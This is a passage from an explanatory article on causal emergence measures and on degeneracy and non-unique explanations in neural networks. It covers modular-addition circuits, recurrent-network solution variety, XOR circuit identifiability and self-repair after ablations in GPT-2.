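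Hoel's defence gives a good reason to test A and B equally often. But the last row of the table describes that experiment, and the detailed description also carries 1 bit there, so the defence doesn't show that the coarse description carries more information.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, conceded part of Aaronson's argument. When they weighted each state by how often the system actually visits it, average EI was no higher at the coarse level. They still found gains for some individual transitions and with other measures of causation.

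### Merging states that behave differently

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 of the four-state network is uncontroversial because they have the same effect. But Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022) showed that maximising EI can also merge states with different effects. It compares this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid with different effects on heart disease. The instruction "raise total cholesterol" is therefore ambiguous, because its effect depends on which kind increases.

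Changing one entry in the four-state network produces the same problem. State 3 now leads to state 1 with probability 80% and to state 4 with probability 20%, and the other states are unchanged. EI is 0.70 bits for the four separate states and 0.82 bits after merging 1, 2 and 3, the highest value for any of the 15 ways of grouping four states. Hoel's original method therefore selects this merger. It gives A a 6.7% chance of moving to B, the average of 0%, 0% and 20%, but no state in A has that chance.

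The merged law also makes wrong predictions over time. If A has a 6.7% chance of moving to B at each step, then the chance of being in B after two steps is 1 − (14/15)², or 12.9%. In the detailed network it is still 6.7%, because a system that starts in A and does not reach state 4 at the first step is in state 1 and stays there. The result depends on whether the states are merged before or after the system runs, so the coarse level does not have its own law. Eberhardt and Lee found that this kind of conflict arises for most transition tables. In one of their examples, with three states and two steps, one order keeps all the states separate and the other merges two of them.

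They also compared maximum EI to the capacity of a communication channel, which is the most information the channel could carry if the sender used it as well as possible. A real sender may do worse. Similarly, a high EI shows what an experimenter could achieve by choosing the right states, but the system may never visit those states with those probabilities. They traced all these difficulties to averaging within merged states and to a uniform distribution unrelated to the system under study.

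The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports a related doubt from the philosopher Dewhurst, who regards causal emergence as a fact about explanations and not as evidence of new causal powers. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later versions of the method that try to repair it by looking for high EI while also requiring the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. It also points out that the uniform distribution is used only to calculate EI, while merging states works with any probabilities. A coarse law can therefore hold even if the argument for causal emergence fails.

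### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel released a revised theory in 2025 as a preprint, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, and published it in January 2026. It drops the factor log₂ n. The new score, which he calls CP for "causal primitives", is

CP = determinism + (1 − causal degeneracy) − 1,

which is the same as determinism minus causal degeneracy. In the original four-state network, CP is 0.406 in detail and 1 after merging.

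Hoel claims that the new theory, unlike the old one, does not depend on a uniform distribution. This is true in the sense that CP still rises from 0.406 to 0.811 when A and B have weights of 3/4 and 1/4. But the information is 0.811 bits in both descriptions. CP rises because it divides that information by the maximum each description could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

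One of his examples leads to the same conclusion. It has eight states in two groups of four, and at first each state leads at random to any member of its group. EI is 1 bit both before and after merging each group, so there is no causal emergence under the old theory, but CP rises from 1/3 to 1. He then gradually changes the network until every state leads only to itself. CP is then 1 at both levels, so merging no longer raises it. But the detailed description carries 3 bits about the next state and the merged one only 1, so CP can be equal at both levels even when merging loses a lot of information.

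A better argument for the revised theory is that Hoel also calculates CP from two simpler quantities, sufficiency and necessity, neither of which involves log₂ n. CP is then sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. The necessity of c for e is 1 minus the probability of e when the system starts in some other state.

In the detailed network, every cause is fully sufficient. But state 1 is not very necessary for the next state to be 1, because two of the three alternatives (states 2 and 3) also lead to 1. The necessity of states 1, 2 and 3 is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 each, while state 4's is 1. The average necessity and CP are both ¾ × 1/3 + ¼ × 1 = 0.5. After merging, the only alternative to A is B, which never leads to A, so necessity and CP are both 1 whatever the weights.

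| Measure | Four states, equal weights | Merged, equal weights | Merged, weights 3/4 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI in bits | 0.811 | 1 | 0.811 |
| CP from determinism and causal degeneracy | 0.406 | 1 | 0.811 |
| CP from sufficiency and necessity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The gain in the last row survives Aaronson's matching condition and does not come from dividing by the number of states. It reflects a real difference. The outcome usually would not have changed if the system had been in a state other than 1, but it would have changed if the system had been outside A. Hoel's example is a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in the room were not, because many other arrangements would have produced it.

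So the revised theory succeeds as an account of which description names the cause that made the difference. Aaronson could accept that without changing his position, since one can also say in terms of the detailed states that being in 1, 2 or 3 was necessary. Hoel agrees that the coarse states in his models are fully reducible to the detailed ones, but maintains that their gains in CP are irreducible by definition. The remaining dispute, which more calculations of CP cannot settle, is whether a higher score means that the coarse level adds causation or only that it describes the existing causation better.

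Hoel also accepts that causal emergence disappears if each detailed state leads with certainty to a different next state, because merging then has no noise or causal degeneracy to remove. He replies that hardly any causal models in science are like this. But if the most fundamental laws did have this form, the gains from merging would depend on how scientists had drawn the boundaries of their models. That is a weaker claim than saying that higher levels add causal power to the world.

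The revised theory gives a clearer answer to Eberhardt and Lee. In the preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) starts a simulated walker in every possible state and compares the predictions of the detailed and merged networks over the next five steps. He discards the merger if the predictions differ at all. This rule excludes the faulty version of A, but it also excludes any useful coarse description that is only approximately right.

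### Many levels at once

Eberhardt and Lee had also complained that the original theory picked out only one coarse level, although scientists use many, such as a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system. In his revised theory, Hoel follows one path from the most detailed description to a coarse one and records how much CP rises at each stage. He uses the entropy of these gains to measure how evenly they are spread, and calls the result emergent complexity. In his examples, it is 1.67 bits for a network whose gain is concentrated at its coarsest level and 2.56 bits for a similar network with structure at intermediate levels.

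Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, considered all such paths together. The score they assigned to a description is

ΔCP = its CP − the highest CP of any finer description beneath it.

A positive score means that a description does better than every more detailed description that can be merged to produce it. One example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle and two sinks. Of the 52 ways to group these states, only four coarse groupings had a positive score. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks, which a person would probably choose, scored highest.

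They also designed a network with structure at one chosen coarse level and none at the levels between it and the individual states. The network consists of two separate directed cycles of four states each. At each step, the system has a 20% chance of staying in its current state and an 80% chance of moving to the next one in the cycle. With all eight states distinct, CP is 0.76. Merging neighbouring pairs lowers it to 0.51, because a system in the first state of a pair is likely to remain in that pair at the next step, while one in the second state will probably leave, and the merged description doesn't distinguish these cases. Merging each whole cycle into a single state raises CP to 1, since the system never leaves its cycle.

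CP measures how reliably a description predicts its own next state, regardless of how much information that prediction contains. In the same network, the two-state description has a perfect score but carries only 1 bit about the next state, while the eight-state description carries 2.28 bits. The two-state description predicts which cycle the system will be in next just as well as the eight-state one, but predicting where in the cycle it will be requires the eight-state description.

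Unlike Hoel's papers on single paths, *Engineering Emergence* does not discard mergers that make wrong predictions over time. Jansma and Hoel report that checking for such mergers made no significant difference to their results. That may be true of the systems they studied, but omitting the check brings back the problem that Eberhardt and Lee found. In the altered four-state network, merging states 1, 2 and 3 gives a CP of 0.82, compared with at most 0.50 for any finer description. The merger therefore gets a large positive score, even though its two-step forecast is almost double the correct value.

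Hoel writes in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* that the revised theory negates the older criticisms. It does resolve the complaint about a single level and, with the strict check, the complaint about ambiguous mergers. It resolves Aaronson's objection only in part, because no version of the theory shows that a coarse state predicts the future better than the detailed state it was calculated from.

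*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* notes that Hoel's original method requires knowing both the detailed dynamics and how to group the states, but that scientists rarely know both. The number of possible groupings also grows very quickly with the number of states. The devices with three working or broken parts have eight states and 4,140 possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel therefore searched only promising groupings, in artificial networks with up to 40 states. Hoel suggests deep neural networks as a future application, but even a network of 40 on/off units has 2⁴⁰ states, or about a trillion, so this will require some other way to choose which states to merge.

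## Small trained networks: many solutions and many explanations for one task

Small neural networks are easier to study than yeast or crabs. Researchers can read every weight exactly, train as many copies as they like, and sometimes test every combination of parts. This makes it possible to separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can different weights compute the same function?
- Can separately trained networks use different methods for the same task?
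- Can one network, with fixed weights, fit several incompatible explanations?

### Different weights, same function

An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another using two tables of weights. W_V determines what the head reads at the first position, and W_O determines what it writes at the second. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses the head as an example of parameter degeneracy, because its output depends on these tables only through their product, W_O W_V.

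Let C be any invertible matrix, so that C⁻¹C changes nothing. If we replace W_V with C W_V and W_O with W_O C⁻¹, the new product is

(W_O C⁻¹)(C W_V) = W_O (C⁻¹C) W_V = W_O W_V.

In the following example, C has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

| | Original weights | Weights after inserting C |
|---|---|---|
| W_V | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 2), (0, 1) |
| W_O | (2, 0), (0, 3) | (2, −2), (0, 3) |
| W_O W_V | (2, 2), (0, 3) | (2, 2), (0, 3) |

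One weight in W_O has changed from 0 to −2, so a weight-by-weight comparison would show a connection in one head that is missing from the other. Both heads still produce the same output for every input. In a head with 64 internal dimensions, C has 64² = 4,096 entries, which can all vary without changing what the head does as long as C stays invertible.

This freedom comes from the network's design. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three further sources that depend on what the network has learned.

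The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations on the training data, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 3 and 5. Weights of 4 and 4, or 8 and 0, would have the same effect, because only the sum matters. The same applies to every neuron in the next layer, so if that layer has 100 neurons, there are 100 independent directions in which the network's weights can change without changing its output on the training data. But the two activations may differ on new data, and then the choice of weights can affect the output.

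The gradients passed back to a layer may also be linearly dependent. A neuron's gradient is how much the output changes per small change in the neuron's input. If two neurons always have equal gradients, raising one's input and lowering the other's by the same amount doesn't change the output. This may hold only for small changes, so linear dependence doesn't always allow the inputs to vary freely without affecting the output.

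Finally, some neurons may be synchronised, meaning that they are always on or off together. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so we normally cannot insert C and C⁻¹ on either side of a layer of such neurons without changing its output. With the same C as before, inputs of 3 and −1 become 2 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2 and 0, and C⁻¹ leaves them unchanged. The original layer would have produced 3 and 0. But the insertion works if the two neurons are synchronised. Inputs of 3 and 2 become 5 and 2, both pass through the ReLU, and C⁻¹ restores 3 and 2. When both are off, the result is zero either way. The entries of C must not be negative, or it might switch a neuron on or off. A block of s synchronised neurons provides up to s² free directions, so four neurons provide up to 16 if they are all synchronised and only four if no two are.

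Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that these three sources are the only ones, and they expect exact synchronisation to be uncommon in real networks. Approximate versions also matter, because they allow weights to change with little effect. The researchers look for this freedom so that they can remove it. They prove that simple networks can be rewritten in new variables so that each free direction due to dependent activations or synchronised neurons eliminates at least one interaction between neighbouring layers. The resulting wiring diagram is sparser and should be easier to read.

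### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, gives a reason to expect parameter degeneracy in networks that have learned well. It starts from the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose loss, or error, is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more of the nearby settings stay within ε of the minimum as ε shrinks.

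Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead w₁², and w₂ can take any value from 0 to 1, the settings with loss below ε form a strip of area 2√ε, so λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

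The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with some probability on every setting and updates those probabilities as data arrive. Among settings that fit equally well, this learner eventually favours regions with a low λ, which the theory predicts will generalise better. If ordinary training behaves similarly, trained networks should have more parameter degeneracy than their design alone requires.

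That "if" matters because ordinary training follows one path through the possible weights instead of weighing them all. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks may not have reached. Two networks can also have the same average loss while making different mistakes, so a broad region of low loss may contain several functions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose replacing the training loss with a "behavioural" loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the original network on every training example.

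They also propose setting ε to a chosen tolerance instead of letting it shrink to zero. If the loss is c²w² + w⁴ and c is very small, w⁴ dominates at a coarse tolerance and λ is about ¼. At a fine enough tolerance, c²w² dominates and λ rises to ½. Twice λ, which they call the effective parameter count, rises from ½ to 1 without any change to the model. As with the two random walkers, how many details matter depends on how closely one looks. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, and the theory's usefulness for explaining real networks depends on it.

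### The clock and the pizza

Parameter degeneracy alone doesn't show that networks use different methods, since the two attention heads in the table perform the same operation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for different methods in networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they added numbers modulo 59.

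Many of these networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. In the "clock" method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in an earlier network, the network adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network has the coordinates of the points and not their angles, so it uses identities such as

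cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

This requires multiplying the two inputs together, which attention can do.

In the "pizza" method, the network averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at 15°, half of 30°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is on the opposite side of the centre at 195°. Doubling 195° gives 390°, which is 30° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. It can double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

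The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the pairs have different sums, 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The networks used several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that pairs that were nearly opposite on one circle were not on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network a single circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three. The circles are degenerate parts because they do the same job for most pairs but fail on different ones.

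The two methods also leave different traces in the output. With one circle and w as the angle between consecutive numbers, the network's score for the answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, but the pizza score depends on how far apart the inputs are. On the 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, yet the pizza score is 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second. Zhong and colleagues fixed one network's attention at a constant value and isolated single circles in it. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A network with ordinary attention showed the pattern expected of a clock.

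They then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. The networks with circles mostly used the pizza method when the share of ordinary attention was low, and mostly used the clock method when it was above a fairly sharp threshold. Wider networks had a higher threshold, probably because width makes the other layers more capable but does little for attention. Some networks may have used different methods on different circles.

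This comparison leaves out most of the networks. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not analyse in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless lists this study among those that found circles to be a "robust empirical regularity". The strict test and the unusual attention settings may partly explain the low share, but it still makes the claim harder to accept without qualification.

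### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4.

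The modulus 59 is prime, so it can't be split up this way, but a network can do something similar with its circles. On one circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the neighbours of 14 are 7 and 21. On another, they are 34 and 53. A neuron that responds to answers near 14 on the first circle can't distinguish 14 from 7 and 21, and a neuron that does the same on the second can't distinguish it from 34 and 53. Only 14 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number they found in trained networks, including clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, also grew logarithmically.

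They compare this to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The programs have different machine code but follow the same steps at a higher level. In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two designs lead to distinct circuits. They treated all the neurons that contribute to one representation as a single object, compared these objects across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both designs produce equivalent shapes.

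Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. The common algorithm better explains how the number of circles depends on the modulus. But to know on which sums a network's confidence is lowest, we also need to know how it combines its inputs, because the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined differed greatly in how much each one's scores depended on the distance between its two inputs. Anyone who treats the networks as equivalent still has to explain that difference.

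### What makes trained networks more alike

Modular addition is only one task. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied variation across 3,400 networks and four tasks. Their networks were recurrent, meaning that the activity at each moment feeds into the next:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t − 1) + U x(t) + b).

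Here h(t) is the activity of the units at time t, x(t) is the input, W and U are tables of weights, b is a set of constants, and tanh is a function that keeps each activity between −1 and 1. The tasks were to remember the latest signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a requested frequency, and keep track of a position from speed and direction. For each task and condition, Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped when they reached a similar, low error. They then measured how much the networks differed in three ways:

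- **Weights:** the distance between two networks' tables W, after renumbering the units to make them match as closely as possible.
- **Dynamics:** the difference between the rules by which their activity changes. For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next moment's activity, then compared the rules after allowing for rotations and reflections.
- **Behaviour:** the spread of the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as sequences twice as long as those in training.

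| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Harder tasks allow fewer workable dynamics, which agrees with an earlier proposal called the contravariance principle. But the networks' weights differed more on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because harder tasks require more feature learning, in which a network reshapes its internal activity instead of relying on the features its random starting weights provide. The weights then move further from their starting values and end up more widely scattered.

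To test this, they varied the strength of feature learning directly. The dynamics became more alike, but the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs became more varied, possibly because the networks had fitted the training task too closely. Similar dynamics during training therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. The result for larger networks holds only when the strength of feature learning stays the same. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

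The weight measure counts some parameter degeneracy as difference between networks. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can reverse the sign of a unit's activity, its constant and all the weights that connect it to anything else without changing the function the network computes. A network of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ such versions. Renumbering the units doesn't make these versions match, so two networks can be far apart by this measure and still use the same method. The measure of dynamics allows for reflections, so it is better evidence of different methods.

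In a later article with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or simplicity penalties for researchers looking for a common mechanism. They recommend the opposite for those modeling differences between individual animals, such as the differences between crabs.

An average distance doesn't show whether the networks fall into distinct types. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions. A simplified description of their dynamics sorted these solutions into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task, although in most training runs one group of units remained largely independent of the others. It recommends checking any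 proposed mechanism in several runs, because a single run can't show whether a feature is general or accidental.

Training many networks in the ordinary way may still miss some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that penalises each new network if its activity is too easy to predict from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks stored information in constantly changing activity instead of the usual steady states, and some performed better in difficult, unfamiliar conditions. So even if 50 networks reach the same solution, the task may allow others that the training procedure rarely finds.

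### More than 45,000 explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about networks trained under identical conditions. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that studied such networks, which had learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. One team concluded that the networks used a generalised version of the clock, while the other concluded that they used a different method.

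In that case, one team may simply have been wrong. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability would single out one explanation even if everyone applied them perfectly. This is the question of identifiability, a term they borrowed from statistics.

They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It was small enough that they could search almost exhaustively for explanations, and they did so in two ways.

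In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with the circuits. They listed every possible circuit, ran each with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They accepted a reading if they could divide each unit's activations into 0s and 1s that agreed with its gate.

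The other search began with the algorithm. XOR can be written in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate formulas and looked for groups of units that might hold each formula's intermediate results. To test a group, they ran the network on one input, copied the group's activations into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They accepted a match only if the predictions were right for every pair of inputs.

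| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of logic-gate readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Total readings of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between the two formulas and groups of units | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect matches, so the second search didn't settle on one algorithm or on one location for it.

Finding many perfect circuits can be a correct result about a network with interchangeable parts, and it doesn't mean that the network works in 45,000 different ways. The device that runs on any one of three parts can run on seven different sets of parts, but a single explanation, "any part is enough", covers it completely. The circuit test shows that a circuit can do the job with the rest of the network deleted, but not that the intact network depends on that circuit.

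Some explanations are also almost the same. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude trivial variations, but an appendix example from another XOR network includes two accepted formulas that assign the same distinctions to the same units. A unit that represents "A and B" in one formula represents "not (A and B)" in the other, which only swaps the labels 0 and 1.

Other explanations differ only in what they imply about situations that never occur. In one circuit from the same appendix, the output depends on two units, x and y. Under one reading, x is 1 when the inputs match, and y is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The output gate could then be "not x" or "y and not x".

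| Inputs | x | y | "Not x" | "y and not x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two gates disagree only in the last row. No input can produce that row, because two inputs that are both 1 always match. An experimenter could produce it by setting the two units directly, then observe the output. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the choice of test, and further interventions could reduce it.

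Such interventions are unlikely to remove all of it. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with two to five units per hidden layer, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, much as harder tasks made the recurrent networks' dynamics more alike. Training to a lower error didn't solve the problem. The researchers even found several explanations for random, untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

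They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, because searching larger layers wasn't feasible. The result shows that the problem can occur within a bigger network, but it is weak evidence about how the problem changes with scale.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

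Méloux and colleagues give reasons for and against requiring a unique explanation. One can take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do or helps someone control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Uniqueness may also be impossible to guarantee, since some of the searches involved are computationally intractable and the assumptions that would ensure a unique answer may be unrealistic.

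The case for uniqueness is that people usually want to know how a network works. Explanations at different levels can all be true, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. If two such explanations have different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places, and both pass every test, passing the tests is not enough to show that either is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one.

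If uniqueness matters, stricter standards might help. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and an extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Another option is to combine several kinds of test. The researchers accept that large language models may not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who believes this should explain why it would disappear with scale.

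The pragmatic view works best when the purpose is specific. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output for ordinary inputs can use either gate in the last table. But anyone who plans to edit the network needs to know which gate is right, because an edit could set both units to 0, and the two gates predict opposite outputs in that case.

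## Name prediction in GPT-2: what happens when the responsible parts are removed

The XOR networks had so few units that Méloux and colleagues could try nearly every circuit. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. The heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so researchers have to trace a circuit step by step, then test it by removing parts. When one team did this for a simple task, the model kept giving the right answer after they removed the heads that seemed to produce it.

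### Finishing a sentence with the right name

The sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and words with higher scores are more probable. The margin is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If the margin is m, "Mary" is eᵐ times as probable as "John", so a margin of 2.57 means "Mary" is about 13 times as probable.

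*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. This test is lenient because it ignores other words the model might rank above the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, presumably by a stricter count.

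Each attention head adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the scores. A head's direct effect is how much its output raises or lowers a word's score. It can also affect the score indirectly, through later heads that use its output. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then copied one head's output from the second run into the first along a single path. They started with the paths that lead straight to the model's output and worked backwards.

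| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Nine heads in layers 0 to 6 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Four "S-inhibition" heads | Bring this information to the last word, "to", and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Three primary name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise her score |
| Two negative name movers | Attend to the same name but lower its score |
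| Eight backup name movers | Raise the right name's score after the primary name movers are gone |

There is good evidence for the main steps. The S-inhibition heads carry information about both the repeated name and its position. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that reversed both, the average margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John. They also used the circuit to find a way to confuse the model. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle makes both names occur twice, and in sentences like this the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

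### Removing the three name movers

Wang and colleagues then removed all three primary name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using a single sentence template and setting the outputs to zero. The margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, which left Mary about 10 times as probable as John, down from 13.

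To find what now produced the answer, Wang and colleagues measured every head's direct effect again. They chose eight heads with large positive effects and called them backups, though they said the number was arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like the primary name movers. Of the remaining four, two paid equal attention to both names and copied both, and two attended mainly to "John". The two negative name movers also changed after the removal, with one lowering Mary's score less than before and the other now raising it.

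Removing the name movers cannot have switched on two of the eight backups. These two are in layer 9, alongside two of the primary name movers and before the third, and heads in the same layer don't read one another's output, so the removal couldn't have changed what they write. Wang and colleagues listed them as backups because the selection was based on each head's effect after the removal, not on how much that effect had grown.

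The removal also exposed a weakness in how researchers check circuits. With all the heads outside it removed, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin, so it was faithful by that measure. But a complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when both lose the same heads. The circuit passed this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, the two margins differed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original margin. The circuit was therefore still missing some parts that matter under removal, and repeated automatic searches may not agree on which parts belong in it.

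Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly turns off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) soon showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout isn't necessary. They studied a larger model, with 7 billion weights, that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

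For most prompts and layers, the total damage from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This was unexpected, because removal destroys the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output. One reason was that a later attention layer raised its own contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The other was that late MLP layers (layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this answer was gone. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

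After removals in early layers, attention accounted for more of the response, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from reduced suppression by the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues found the robustness puzzling, since a model in ordinary use never loses a layer. They conjectured that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can work without them.

### Several causes of self-repair

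In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

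For many heads in later layers, self-repair offset part of the effect of removing the head on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Removing a head sometimes even raised the score. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms.

The first source of compensation is a scaling step. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The score has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around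 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they didn't regard the figure as precise.

The second mechanism, which McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers, is that a later part subtracts less from the score when an earlier part is removed. If one part adds 1 to a score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first part also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to small groups of neurons, which differed between prompts. In one model, they identified the ten neurons that compensated most for the loss of a certain head on each word, and no neuron was among the ten for more than 16% of the words.

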